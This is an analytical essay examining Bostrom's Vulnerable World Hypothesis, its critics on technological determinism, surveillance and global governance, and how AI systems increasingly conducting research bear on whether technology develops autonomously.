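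On the material reading, "if A then B" is false only when A is true and B is false. "If a forty-tonne lorry comes, the bridge will collapse" is then true if no lorry comes, however strong the bridge. The hypothesis would likewise be true if development stopped next year or a world government took over, even if the urn held no black balls. Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that the world will soon leave the semi-anarchic default condition for unrelated reasons. The hypothesis then has at least a 70 per cent chance of being true, whatever technologies are possible. This cannot be what anyone means, because Bostrom ties the case for surveillance and global governance to the probability of the hypothesis, and people would then have more reason to want a world government the surer they were of getting one anyway.

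On the probabilistic reading, a person should believe "if A then B" to the extent that B is likely assuming A is true. A strong bridge no longer counts as weak just because no lorry comes. This is also the most natural way to read Bostrom's sentence, but it has a less obvious problem. If someone learns that a forty-tonne lorry drove onto the bridge and that the council had left the barrier open, they should suspect that the council had already strengthened the bridge.

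Weak government can be evidence of safety in the same way. Suppose there are even odds that a black ball is within reach. If one is, governments have a 90 per cent chance of seeing it coming and reforming in time. If not, they have a 10 per cent chance of reforming anyway. Someone who then supposes that governments did not reform should put the chance of a black ball at

(0.5 × 0.1)/(0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.1

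The chance of devastation on that supposition is therefore at most 10 per cent, although the chance of a black ball was 50 per cent. The chance of devastation is low because governments tend to respond to danger, a tendency the defence was supposed to make irrelevant.

A counterfactual reading avoids this. It asks what would happen if development went on and governance stayed weak, with physics, biology and people otherwise as they are. The engineer means something like this when supposing that the lorry drives onto the bridge as it stands. On this reading, the hypothesis in the example has about a 50 per cent chance of being true, however likely governments are to reform. The hypothesis stays informative, and the reading suits Bostrom's purpose, because people deciding whether to strengthen governance need to know what would happen if they didn't. It doesn't quite match his wording, since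 "if technological development continues" is not a counterfactual, but the difference may be small. The philosopher Dorothy Edgington argues in *Counterfactuals* that the suppositional view works for counterfactuals too. If so, the two readings may differ mainly in which facts a person holds fixed when making the supposition.

The counterfactual reading works only if people suppose that governance is still weak when the black ball arrives. If they suppose only that the ball arrives, its arrival might itself cause governments to reform. The philosopher David Lewis discusses this kind of case in *Finkish Dispositions*. A disposition is "finkish" if the event that would reveal it also removes it. For example, a weak bridge is still weak even if it never collapses because a watchman props it up whenever a lorry approaches. Critics who expect governments to act in time are in effect saying that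 the world's vulnerability is finkish. A defender can correctly reply that the world is still vulnerable. But if governments would always act in time, it is hard to see why anyone should worry, so the defender also has to claim that they may fail to.

### Four probabilities

The defence works for some of the claims inside the hypothesis and not for others, as an example with invented figures shows. Assume that development continues, and suppose someone puts the chance that a black ball is among the possible technologies at 0.5. If there is one, they think research has a 0.8 chance of reaching it. They put the chance that the default condition still holds when it arrives at 0.5, and the chance of devastation in that case at 0.9. The overall risk is

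0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.18

or 18 per cent. The table compares this with the estimates of someone who has more confidence in governments and someone who doubts that research would ever find the black ball.

| | Existence | Attainment | Persistence | Devastation | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 18% |
| More confidence in governments | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 3.6% |
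| More doubt about discovery | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 4.5% |

The person with more confidence in governments does not disagree with Bostrom, who never says that the default condition will persist. As the defence implies, they can lower their estimate of the risk by four-fifths without disputing the hypothesis.

The person who doubts discovery does disagree with Bostrom. They put the probability of attainment at 0.2, while he writes that the dangerous capabilities "will at some point be attained" if development continues. Perhaps they accept Nielsen's view that most technologies will never be discovered, because there are too many possibilities for any amount of intelligence or computing power to search. Yet their estimate of the overall risk is almost the same as the other person's, so how worried someone is about the future is a poor guide to whether they accept the hypothesis.

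The word "will" is the weak point of the defence, because Bostrom makes disaster conditional on weak governance but makes the attainment of dangerous capabilities conditional only on continued technological development. That forecast may be true, but showing that civilisation would be vulnerable to such capabilities does not support it. The evidence on simultaneous discovery and on technologies that people have refused bears on the forecast, and it is mixed.

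The defence fully protects only a weaker claim, that some possible technology would very probably devastate a civilization like the present one if people reached it while policing and global governance were weak. Someone could believe this without any theory of how technology develops. Bostrom's looser statement, about "some level of technology" at which civilization is almost certainly destroyed, comes close to this claim. A popular account, FBK Magazine's *For a Human-Centered AI*, states the weaker claim explicitly, describing a level of technology that would have this effect "if reached". Because people use both versions, it is easy to call for action on the basis of the stronger one and fall back on the weaker one when someone mentions determinism.

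Bostrom's argument would lose little if he said that people may well, rather than will, attain such capabilities. The case for precautions would survive, because even a 4.5 per cent risk of an event that kills 15 per cent of the world's population amounts to about 55 million expected deaths. But if attainment is uncertain, people might be able to make it less likely. In the table, cutting attainment from 0.8 to 0.2 reduces the risk almost as much as cutting persistence from 0.5 to 0.1. The direction of research would then deserve nearly as much attention as policing and global governance.

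### Possible technologies and the societies around them

Even the weaker claim assumes that some possible technologies are dangerous whether or not anyone has invented them. The original urn metaphor makes this assumption seem simple. In his revised version, Bostrom lets a ball's texture give a clue to its colour and replaces the single hand with "a throng of scuffling prospectors" who reach into the urn "in hopes of gold and glory, and citations".

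In the revised urn model, society has a role because whoever pays or praises the prospectors influences where they reach. Ćirković complains that Bostrom treats the development of technology as an essentially random process. That is a fair criticism of the original urn but less so of the revised one, where the prospectors have motives and can feel some of what they are about to pull out. Even in the revised model, though, society affects which technologies people get, and when, but not how dangerous they are.

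Nielsen once held a similar view, that whether an easy recipe for catastrophe exists depends only on the laws of physics and the technology a civilization already has. He now considers this too simple. Whether a molecule can cause a pandemic, for example, depends partly on how well existing immune systems can make antibodies against it, which is partly an accident of history. He concludes that a technology's destructive power is "not purely intrinsic", and that the hypothesis is about combinations of technologies and their surroundings. A technology could therefore become more or less dangerous as others are invented.

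A danger that depends on its surroundings can still be real. A key's power to open a door depends on the lock, but whether it opens the door is a matter of fact. Philosophers disagree about whether such powers, or dispositions, can depend on anything outside the object. Seungbae Park explains that Lewis, Mark Johnston and George Molnar hold that all dispositions are intrinsic, while Jennifer McKitrick argues that some are not. Park thinks her examples fail. In *Finkish Dispositions*, Lewis discusses the idea that dispositions can come in pairs, so that each of two things is disposed to respond to the other.

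A defender doesn't need to settle whether the danger belongs to the technology, the society or both. They can claim only that a certain technology would devastate a society with certain features. But they then have to describe the society as well as the technology, which is much of what the critics wanted. The default condition doesn't describe the society in enough detail, because it leaves out things such as hospitals and food reserves that would affect how many people died.

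Social constructivists can object more radically that an artefact has no fixed identity until people use it. In Pinch and Bijker's history of the bicycle, some people saw the high-wheeler as a dangerous machine, while athletic young men saw it as a chance to show off. On this view, the urn cannot contain finished technologies, because people partly decide what a technology is after they have it. For example, people had been flying in airliners for decades when hijackers used them to destroy the World Trade Center in 2001. The aircraft had not changed, so it is hard to say what colour the ball was or when anyone drew it.

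In the early 1990s the computer scientist Rob Kling objected to this way of thinking, pointing out that it is much harder to kill a platoon of soldiers with roses than with bullets. The sociologists Keith Grint and Steve Woolgar replied that even the effects of a gunshot involve interpretation, since someone has to decide, for instance, what caused a death. They are right about that, but a different decision about the cause would not change the fact that the person died.

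The constructivists make a better point when they argue that nobody could list every technology in advance, along with everything people might do with it. This makes the existence claim harder to check, but no less likely to be true. If people keep finding new uses for old inventions, some of those uses may be terrible, and a technology that civilization has had for years could make it vulnerable.

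### A map of what people could build

Ćirković's proposal to map the black balls and leave them in the urn requires describing technologies before they exist. He thinks this is possible because engineers develop technology in steps they can explain, usually in terms of technologies they already have. For things nobody can build yet, he recommends exploratory engineering, Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg's term for working out which techniques are compatible with known physics and could plausibly be developed by future scientists.

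His model is a database in Karl Schroeder's novel *Lady of Mazes* (2005). The main character can select any invention and see all the others it requires. She can also switch views to see "the anthropology and politics" that went with spears, bows and cannon, so even this ideal, fictional map of technology includes the societies that use it.

A case Ćirković mentions in a footnote shows both what such a map might achieve and where it might mislead. Before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, he had read H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free* (1914), which describes a war fought with atomic bombs. Wells knew that radioactive elements contained a great deal of energy, and he correctly guessed, three decades early, that people would use it in weapons. But his bombs go on exploding long after they land, and one man can carry enough energy in a handbag to wreck half a city. The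 first real atomic bombs each weighed more than four tonnes. Wells overestimated how much one person could do with such a weapon, which is what matters most for a Type-1 vulnerability.

Ćirković considers the objection that the space of technologies is too complex to map, especially where a technology would cause harm through culture, as a much more powerful version of today's deepfakes might. He replies that experts have often been wrong about what is impossible. The philosopher Auguste Comte, for example, said that nobody would ever learn the chemical composition of distant stars. Ćirković admits that such cases don't prove that mapping will work, but he thinks they put the burden of proof on the sceptic. This is too generous to his proposal, because experts have also promised many things that never arrived, and people remember those less well. Someone who asks governments to rely on a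 map of possible technologies should first show that such a map would have been accurate in the past, perhaps by having historians reconstruct what scientists in 1930 could have put on one.

### Institutions and ideologies as technologies

Bostrom's broad definition of technology offers another possible answer to the complaint that he treats technology as something outside society. The definition covers all "instrumentally efficacious templates and procedures", so a technology can be part of society. He suggests, for instance, that an economic mechanism built on cryptography might make it far easier for organized crime to expand. He also imagines a "runaway mob" that kills everyone who refuses to join it and so keeps growing. New inventions could make such mobs easier to start or harder to stop.

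This broad definition of technology answers the narrow complaint that Bostrom thinks only about machines. But it also counts treaties, inspection systems and designs for a world government as technologies. If technological development continues in this sense, people will go on inventing ways to govern themselves, including ways to leave the semi-anarchic default condition. The urn would then contain remedies as well as dangers, and nobody could say in advance which would come out first.

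A defender can reply that people often invent an institution without adopting it. In 1946 the American government proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have placed nuclear energy under international control, but the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on it. This reply is fair, but it also means that what happens depends on bargaining and trust as well as on what people have invented, as a believer in social shaping would expect.

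Bostrom's broad definition of "technology" also makes development look harder to stop. He says that under this definition, a complete halt would require people almost everywhere to give up inventing things. Hardly anyone wants that, and critics who talk about halting technology usually mean certain machines, organisms or weapons. His argument against a general halt doesn't show that these narrower halts would fail, and he accepts some of them himself.

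The broad definition also complicates the historical record. In 1856 a young Xhosa prophet in southern Africa, Nongqawuse, announced that the dead would rise and drive out the British if the people killed their cattle and stopped planting crops. The Xhosa were already losing land to the colonists and cattle to disease, and many obeyed. According to the historian Jeff Peires, they killed about 400,000 cattle, and some 40,000 people starved. If a prophecy is a technology, this comes much closer to a black ball than anything that happened on Easter Island. Bostrom could exclude the prophecy because it did not work and so was not "instrumentally efficacious". But ideologies that ruin their believers seldom work as the believers hoped, so this reply would exclude many of the ideologies his definition is supposed to cover.

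If nearly every new idea is a technology, the hypothesis amounts to saying that people who keep having new ideas will eventually have a ruinous one unless something stops them. That is hard to call technological determinism, but only because it is no longer about technology in particular. Defenders would do better to make one claim about devices and organisms and another about ideologies and institutions. Bostrom's main arguments about easy weapons support only the first, because a pathogen can kill people who have never heard of it, while a dangerous ideology has to persuade people before it can do much harm.

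### When the "if" disappears

Calling the hypothesis conditional is a good defence only while people remember the condition. In *If and Then* (2007), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann argued that people who discuss future technology often forget such conditions. He was writing about nanotechnology and human enhancement, twelve years before Bostrom published his article. Nordmann says that "an imagined future overwhelms the present" in what he calls an "if and then" statement, which begins with something that might become possible and ends with a consequence that seems to need attention now.

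Nordmann's clearest example is research on ageing. It is reasonable to say that if people could ever conquer ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was a kind of murder. He objects when this turns into the claim that anyone who doubts such research today is an accomplice to murder.

He also quotes the draft minutes of a workshop on devices that let paralysed patients spell out words by concentrating. The devices transmitted 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 a few years later. At a similar rate of progress, according to the minutes, they might be as fast as natural speech by 2020. Nordmann thought this extrapolation made weak evidence look like a sign of great things to come. It was too optimistic, but not absurdly so, since by 2023 researchers had reported implants that produced 60 to 80 words a minute, about half the speed of conversation.

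Nordmann accepts some conditionals about the future, such as the claim that the Netherlands will be under water within decades if global warming continues on its present course. People respond to that claim by asking whether the trend is real and how to stop it, and nobody has called for an ethics of living under water. He thinks people should examine the condition before they argue about its consequences, because "ethical concern is a scarce resource" and remote possibilities can distract from problems that already exist.

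Nordmann criticizes Bostrom by name for a remark from 2006. Bostrom had written that assuming human-level AI is impossible, or thousands of years away, seems at least as unwarranted as assuming the opposite. He added that anyone who describes the world of 2050 without it is making a big assumption. Nordmann accuses him of moving from "we cannot be sure" to "both outcomes are equally likely". The accusation has some merit, but after twenty years of progress in AI, Bostrom's remark looks cautious. Nordmann also criticizes people who were preparing for an age of abundance in case factories that assemble goods molecule by molecule arrived within twenty to fifty years. Nearly twenty years later, there is no sign of such factories. Neither case shows whether speculation is useful in general, but they suggest that the phrasing of a conditional is a poor guide to which prospects deserve attention.

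Parts of Bostrom's 2019 article do fit Nordmann's description. When Bostrom imagines a blogger who explains how to cause mass destruction, he writes that the post might be going up "as you are reading these words". He keeps the word "might", but he moves an imagined danger into the reader's present. Readers can also overlook the conditional. In a discussion of the forum essay *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, one participant thought that the essay did not really disagree with Bostrom. Another answered that Bostrom explicitly advocates worldwide surveillance, and quoted his statement that civilization would need it in order to have a general capacity to deal with easy weapons of mass destruction. That statement is about what one kind of safety would require, and it doesn't follow that the safety would justify the surveillance. But the statement appears in a list headed "Policy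 Implications", so readers can reasonably take it as advice.

The best reply to Nordmann is that people can prepare for something without believing that it will happen. Homeowners who buy fire insurance still regard a fire as only possible, but they multiply its small probability by the large loss it would cause. For a harm as great as Bostrom's threshold, even a chance of a few per cent justifies serious effort. Waiting for a visible trend, as people could with global warming, may also be a mistake, because a black ball might arrive without warning.

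This reply is right, but it needs a probability to start from. Insurers know roughly how often houses burn down, while the figures in the four-factor example are invented. Without some evidence about how likely the condition is to be met, the same reasoning would justify preparing for any imaginable disaster, provided it was bad enough.

Nordmann's comparison with global warming suggests how to supply that evidence. He complains that enthusiasts fail to distinguish what the laws of nature permit from what people can actually build. Scientists can study that difference for mirror bacteria by working out which steps remain, how hard each one is and who is working on it, so the "if" is a question for present research. There is nothing left to study about easy nukes, since physicists have already ruled them out.

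Easy nukes can still be a good thought experiment. Nordmann has no objection to improbable scenarios that help people understand themselves, and he compares them to Descartes's evil demon, which philosophers take seriously without believing in it. Sven Ove Hansson, in *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?*, similarly thinks extreme examples can be justified in foundational moral philosophy if the principles under discussion are supposed to hold even in extreme cases. He finds unrealistic scenarios harder to justify in applied ethics, where they may divert attention from urgent problems. Johnson and Romanis (2023), however, warn in *The relationship between speculation and translation in Bioethics* that judging all bioethics by its practical impact could wrongly limit speculative work.

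Bostrom uses easy nukes to explain what a vulnerability is and to make readers take the prospect of one seriously. The false physics doesn't matter for the explanation. But to show that a real danger is likely enough to act on, a defender needs cases like mirror bacteria, where new evidence could still raise or lower the estimated likelihood.

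## Whether determinism returns in the policy recommendations

Of Bostrom's four ways to stabilize the world, only the first restricts technology, while the others change people's motives, policing or global governance. If new evidence showed that a black ball was likely enough to act on, someone who believes that dangerous inventions will arrive whatever anyone does would skip the first and look for ways to live with the inventions. Critics suspect Bostrom of doing this, which would bring the determinism he keeps out of the hypothesis back into his advice.

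### How the argument reaches surveillance

Bostrom argues largely by elimination. He thinks a complete halt to invention is unrealistic and would do too much harm. Changing motives would do little, because some vulnerabilities need only one willing attacker, and nobody could eliminate the apocalyptic residual entirely. He argues that narrower measures (secrecy, control of materials and the threat of punishment) would all fail in a case like easy nukes. He concludes that anyone who takes the hypothesis seriously "must consider" policing and global governance.

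Bostrom illustrates intensive policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could watch every inmate. Everyone wears a deliberately Orwellian-sounding "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that transmit continuously. Software looks for suspicious activity and alerts officers, who can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. He estimates that if the system cost $140 per person a year, covering the whole world would take less than 1 per cent of world GDP, and savings on ordinary crime might pay for it.

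He also considers locking people up in advance. He thinks that if a few major cities were destroyed, the public would probably support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. If one person in a million is undeterrable, as he supposes, that would mean about 820,000 innocent prisoners. Keeping to that ratio would also require remarkably good evidence, because the authorities could wrongly suspect only one innocent person in 10,000.

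Bostrom argues that policing within states is not enough, because a single country that refused to watch its citizens could shelter the person who releases a pathogen. Such policing also wouldn't stop governments from attacking one another. It might make wars worse, because the bloodiest ones have depended on states that could tax, conscript and persuade their people very effectively. He therefore adds global governance. He says that, for the purposes of the hypothesis, a single superpower able to impose its will on everyone else in an emergency would be enough.

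The forum post *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* points out that a case for worldwide surveillance needs the premise that surveillance is the best way to reduce the risk of global catastrophes. The post also notes that the assumption of continuing technological development is "not uncontroversial". The premise depends on that assumption, because surveillance looks like the best option only if people cannot avoid developing the dangerous technology.

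Bostrom has two reasons for doubting that people can avoid black balls by choosing which technologies to develop. The first is that nobody knows which technologies are black balls, so people could avoid the dangers they foresee and still run into another. The second is that somebody will rediscover whatever the rest agree to leave alone. Only the second reason resembles determinism. The first would justify some general protection even if governments could stop any research they chose. It is probably also the more important reason to Bostrom, since he wants "a general ability" to deal with vulnerabilities, including ones nobody has thought of.

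### Cremer and Kemp's trap

Cremer and Kemp argue that the techno-utopian approach leaves humanity in a trap. If people keep developing technology, the dangers become great enough to require ubiquitous surveillance. If people stop, they never reach technological maturity, Bostrom's term for a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest possible. By his definition, that failure is an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp call the trap an "idiosyncratic feature" of the approach, because people who don't regard a less technological future as a catastrophe can consider stopping.

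They are right about how much harm he thinks stopping would do. In the 2019 article, Bostrom says that a complete halt would be bad enough to constitute an existential catastrophe, which he calls "permanent stagnation". This is an odd standard to use in an article that deliberately sets a lower threshold. A world that stopped inventing tomorrow might carry on for centuries without losing 15 per cent of its people or half its output, so a halt need not devastate civilization by the article's own definition. There are more ordinary reasons to regret a halt, which don't depend on sharing Bostrom's hopes for the far future. In a note, he describes a "bleeding world", which constantly loses value because, for example, people die of ageing or suffer in ways that better technology could prevent.

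Cremer and Kemp also dispute the philosopher Toby Ord's claim that giving up further technological development would ensure that natural risks destroy humanity. They cite Ord's own best guess that the natural risk of extinction is at most 0.05 per cent a century. At that rate, humanity would have a 95 per cent chance of lasting another 10,000 years and an even chance of lasting almost 140,000. Ord is right in the very long run, but humanity would have plenty of time to reconsider giving up technological development.

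The other side of the trap fits Bostrom's text less well. Cremer and Kemp write that he considers it "hardly realistic" to discontinue "certain technological developments". They take the phrase from a magazine version of the argument. In the 2019 article, he calls only a halt to nearly all invention "hardly realistic", and he accepts narrower limits. He tells researchers not to work on biological weapons, or on forms of geoengineering that would let individuals drastically alter the climate on their own. He also suggests starting with partial measures, such as background checks in some laboratories and stricter checks on who buys biotechnology supplies.

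Bostrom presents the case for surveillance and global governance as a "pro tanto" reason, one that counts in their favour but that other reasons may outweigh. He says he leaves out most of the objections because they are already well known. His argument allows readers to give up a few lines of research, continue the rest and reject the freedom tags.

Bostrom's policy recommendations are unavoidable only for people who insist on protection against every possible black ball. Bostrom comes close to insisting on it when he warns that partial measures cover only some cases, perhaps temporarily, and that fundamental changes in policing and governance "may be the only way" to get general protection. Cremer and Kemp would have a stronger argument if they directly attacked the demand for complete protection. Nobody expects other policies to provide complete safety, and even Bostrom claims only that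 policing and governance together would stabilize "most vulnerabilities".

Cremer and Kemp also question whether surveillance would work. They say there is little or no evidence that mass surveillance has prevented terrorist attacks in the United States, and that the main producers of dangerous technology (armed forces, powerful states and huge technology companies) often control the surveillance. The record on terrorism is weak evidence about a system that could watch everyone in real time, which no country has tried. Their second objection is harder to answer, because better technology would not change who controls the surveillance.

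### Changing the order of inventions

Bostrom's main proposal for influencing technology itself is differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. He first proposed it in 2002. His examples of protective technologies include a vaccine that is available before the pathogen, air filters, better outbreak monitoring and ways to detect secret weapons programmes.

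The simple model of a slow government also shows how much timing can matter even when every technology eventually arrives. Suppose a dangerous technology is due in twenty years and the defence against it in twenty-five, with a yearly hazard of 0.2 in between that someone devastates civilization. The chance of surviving the gap is 37 per cent. If researchers delay the dangerous technology by three years and bring the defence forward by one, both technologies still arrive, but the gap shrinks to one year and the chance of surviving it rises to 82 per cent.

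Cremer and Kemp ask why speeding up some fields of technology and slowing down others should be easier than a ban. Somebody would have to predict, years ahead, which future technologies will be dangerous, and governments would then have to control the pace of interlinked fields around the world. An outright ban or moratorium looks simpler, and Cremer and Kemp say nobody has fully explained why scholars of existential risk prefer the more complicated policy. They suspect the reason is determinism, or something that looks identical to it in practice.

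Part of their objection applies equally to bans, because a government also has to foresee that a technology is dangerous before it can ban it. The policies also overlap, since a five-year moratorium on the dangerous technology in the example above would close the gap completely and so is one way of carrying out differential development. The main difference is that a permanent ban has to hold forever, while a delay has to hold only until the defence is ready and does some good even if it breaks down early. Differential development also doesn't have to wait for a treaty, since one funder can move money from one line of research to another. These are good reasons to think differential development is often more feasible than a permanent ban, and they don't depend on technology being unstoppable.

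Bostrom concedes that differential development does not solve the problem where protection is much harder to develop than destruction, or where destruction keeps the advantage however far technology advances. These cases require either a lasting ban or policing good enough to make the technology safe to have. A better version of Cremer and Kemp's question applies here, because both options need restraint to hold indefinitely, and it is not obvious that policing would hold better than a ban.

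### Tabarrok's case against a world government

Maxwell Tabarrok, who wants faster technological progress, criticizes Bostrom's remedies from nearly the opposite position. In *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* (2022), he supposes that the urn contains black balls and sets aside the value of freedom for its own sake, but argues that a world government with the powers Bostrom describes would probably increase the risk of catastrophe.

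He borrows the idea of instrumental convergence from AI safety, which holds that agents with very different goals will tend to seek power because it helps with almost any goal. A government charged with preventing catastrophe for centuries would first have to stay in power. It would have reason to crush dissent, and to suppress even harmless inventions if they might enrich its rivals. It would also want the most dangerous technologies for itself. Bostrom's own policy sketches include AI that monitors everyone and a world authority that might keep nuclear weapons to deter anyone from building new ones.

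Tabarrok also doubts that such a government would use its power to reduce risk. Most states could end harmful farm subsidies, but they don't, because a small, well-organized group benefits. Bostrom writes that effective global governance would make it "trivial" to stop states from using a black ball, but Tabarrok replies that a government able to solve a problem may not solve it. He adds that states have committed many of history's worst massacres within their own borders, and that a world government would not prevent such massacres and might make them easier.

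One commenter on the essay objected that Bostrom calls the solution trivial without saying that governments would adopt it, and that "effective" may already imply that the government has the right aims. That is a fair reading, but it makes Bostrom's sentence much less useful, because the hard part is then getting such a government. The commenter also suggested that people might need unusually strong controls only for a while, and only over certain activities. Tabarrok answered that nobody has a reliable way to take such powers back.

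Some people thought Tabarrok had mistaken analysis for advocacy, and he replied that the article is "overall unclear". Bostrom admits that if the wrong group captured a world government, "it could be game over for political progress", and in a note he accepts that stronger policing or governance could make some vulnerabilities worse. He and Tabarrok agree that the danger exists but disagree about its size. Tabarrok's evidence comes from ordinary states, many of which acted partly out of fear of their neighbours. This is good reason to distrust a world government, but it can't show that one would be more dangerous than the black ball.

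Tabarrok's alternative is to invent widely and quickly, in the hope of finding an antidote to each black ball in time. He assumes that every dangerous technology has one. If people draw one ball at a time, there is an even chance that a black ball comes out before its antidote. If they draw several at once, the two may come out together. He is right that this lowers the risk, but the reduction can be small. With 100 balls drawn ten at a time, the chance that the black ball comes first falls only from 50 to about 45 per cent.

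A commenter made the more serious objection that inventing an antidote does not put it to use. A weapon may need to work only once, in one place, while a defence may have to work everywhere. Suppose a vaccine takes one year to invent and four to manufacture and distribute, with the same yearly hazard of 0.2. Doubling the speed of research would shorten the wait from five years to four and a half, and raise the chance of survival only from 37 to 41 per cent. Tabarrok replied that by "antidote" he could mean a technology cheap and powerful enough to counter the danger if both arrived together. With that definition his argument works, but it is much harder to believe that every black ball has an antidote.

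### Doubts about restraint, hopes for government

Bostrom has some good reasons to be more hopeful about policing than about a halt to invention. A law against mass murder has far more support than a law against research, because nearly everyone wants some new inventions and hardly anyone wants a stranger to destroy their city. Surveillance tools are also getting cheaper. But few critics propose a general halt, and these reasons are much weaker evidence that policing is easier than closing one dangerous line of research.

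On that narrower comparison, restraint may do better. Suppose a single release of a pathogen would cause disaster, and all of the roughly 8,200 people in the apocalyptic residual attempt one. For a 90 per cent chance that none succeeds, the police can miss no more than about one attempt in 78,000. Now suppose the pathogen does not exist yet and a hundred laboratories could create it. For the same 90 per cent chance that none does, each laboratory's risk of defecting can be as high as about one in 950. Neither calculation allows for people influencing one another, and the number of capable laboratories may grow. Still, supervising a hundred known institutions is usually easier than catching thousands of unknown individuals.

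A government that could monitor everyone's private activities could presumably also close a laboratory. Bostrom seems to accept this, since he says that global governance should include the ability to "regulate development races and deployment of potential black-ball technologies". He had found restricting technology to be of limited promise, but here it is something a stronger government could do. This suggests a charitable reading on which today's states cannot reliably restrain invention but better institutions might, which is consistent and not very determinist.

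The article is less consistent in the tests it applies. Bostrom asks whether a halt to technology is realistic and what would be lost. But he asks mainly whether policing and global governance would protect civilization if they existed, and he says he will discuss their difficulties only a little and their drawbacks hardly at all. Restraint would also pass that easier test, because a world where nobody developed a black ball would be safe from it.

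Bostrom considers two routes to worldwide surveillance. A visible danger might frighten governments into a crash programme. Or society might drift there as monitoring becomes cheaper and more convenient, until "just one more turn of the screw" completes the system. The second route is the most determinist part of his recommendations, because people get the Panopticon without deciding to have it, much as Winner's "technological drift" would lead one to expect.

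Bostrom sees no comparable trend towards global governance, so that half of his remedy depends on deliberate choice by rival states, which he says have failed to solve easier problems. The history of human cloning and other refused technologies is mixed evidence that people can give up a dangerous line of research, but no government has ever been able to compel every state. On this evidence, he should be at least as hopeful about giving up particular lines of research as he is about global governance.

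## Whether AI-driven research makes technology autonomous

People can give up a dangerous line of research only if they control what researchers work on. Jacques Ellul and Langdon Winner doubted that people have this control, and they were writing when every researcher was human. AI systems now do a large part of the research at some companies, so technology may now develop by itself in a literal sense.

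### What Ellul and Winner meant

The word "autonomous" combines the Greek words for "self" and "law". Winner starts from Kant, for whom a will is autonomous if it follows a law it gives itself and heteronomous if it follows one from outside. Machines have no will, but the idea of autonomous technology bothers people because, if technology follows its own law, people must be obeying a law from outside.

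Ellul explained how this could happen in *The Technological Society* (1954). He uses "technique" to mean every method that people have made as efficient as they can, including machinery, advertising and office administration. Once people can calculate which method is most efficient, he argues, they no longer really choose, because anyone who prefers another method loses to those who use the most efficient one. He also argues that technique grows without anyone directing it. Thousands of ordinary technicians each make a small improvement, and every solution creates problems that require more technique, as cars created a need for traffic engineers. Ellul compares the individual in this process to "a slug inserted into a slot machine", a false coin that starts the machine and then plays no further part.

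Winner describes a related process, "reverse adaptation", in which people adjust their ends to suit the means they have. A school does this if it introduces tests to find out what pupils have learned and ends up teaching whatever the tests can measure.

Neither idea requires machines to have desires. Technology could be autonomous in this sense even if people made every decision, as long as their decisions did not change how it developed.

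Believers in social shaping answer that the decisions do make a difference. Somebody has to decide what counts as efficient, for instance, and the mill owners who replaced water power with steam meant something different by "efficient" than their workers would have. *Why do we need social singularity?*, an August 2026 paper by the philosopher Petr Jedlička, cites the historian Alex Roland, who uses the familiar image of the open door but thinks people act twice, when they open the door and when they go through it. Jedlička adds that those who want to go through may hire others to open it.

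The need to hire people has been a modest check on technology, because employees can object. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project in 1944 after learning that Germany was not building a bomb, though the work went on without him. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a contract to help the American military analyse drone footage, and the company did not renew it. Protests and resignations have less effect on a company whose AI systems do its research. AI could therefore weaken social control over technology even without choosing its own goals.

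### Who decides what in late 2026

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), which reports that Claude, the company's model, led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. According to 吕 (2026), in *Anthropic公开AI研发自动化数据，透明化压力给到OpenAI等竞品*, "led" means that a person sets a high-level goal and Claude does most of the work from start to finish, while people supervise, inspect the results and make the final decisions. For example, if a data system fails overnight, an engineer can give Claude the error report and tell it to fix the problem. KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that Claude at least collaborated on more than 90 per cent of the work but did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

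IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorted them into categories. Claude, Anthropic's own model, studied how staff and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level of automation. Anthropic admits that the line between collaborating and leading is partly subjective. The exact share of work that Claude leads is therefore somewhat uncertain, but its rise from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent in six months is too large for borderline cases to explain.

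A single percentage also hides differences between the parts of research. People still choose most of the questions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 programming sessions and found that in a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. In early September OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of building an automated research intern, and it aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. 吕 reports that the intern is still weakest at deciding what to do, and people often have to step in on tasks longer than four hours. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none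 of the designs useful.

Models are getting better at smaller choices. *When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic in June 2026, describes a test based on 129 moments in real sessions when a researcher had taken an unproductive detour. Anthropic gave models only the work up to that point and asked for a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session had turned out, rated the best model's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for the best model five months earlier. But in 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20 per cent of the time. Models that improve on researchers' choices mainly when those choices are poor are useful for second opinions, but shouldn't yet direct the research.

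AI systems do much more of the research themselves. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Claude made it about three times as fast on average in May 2025, and about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic also gave a team of agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) an open problem about whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had closed 23 per cent of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97 per cent of the gap in 800 hours of combined work. But people had picked the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

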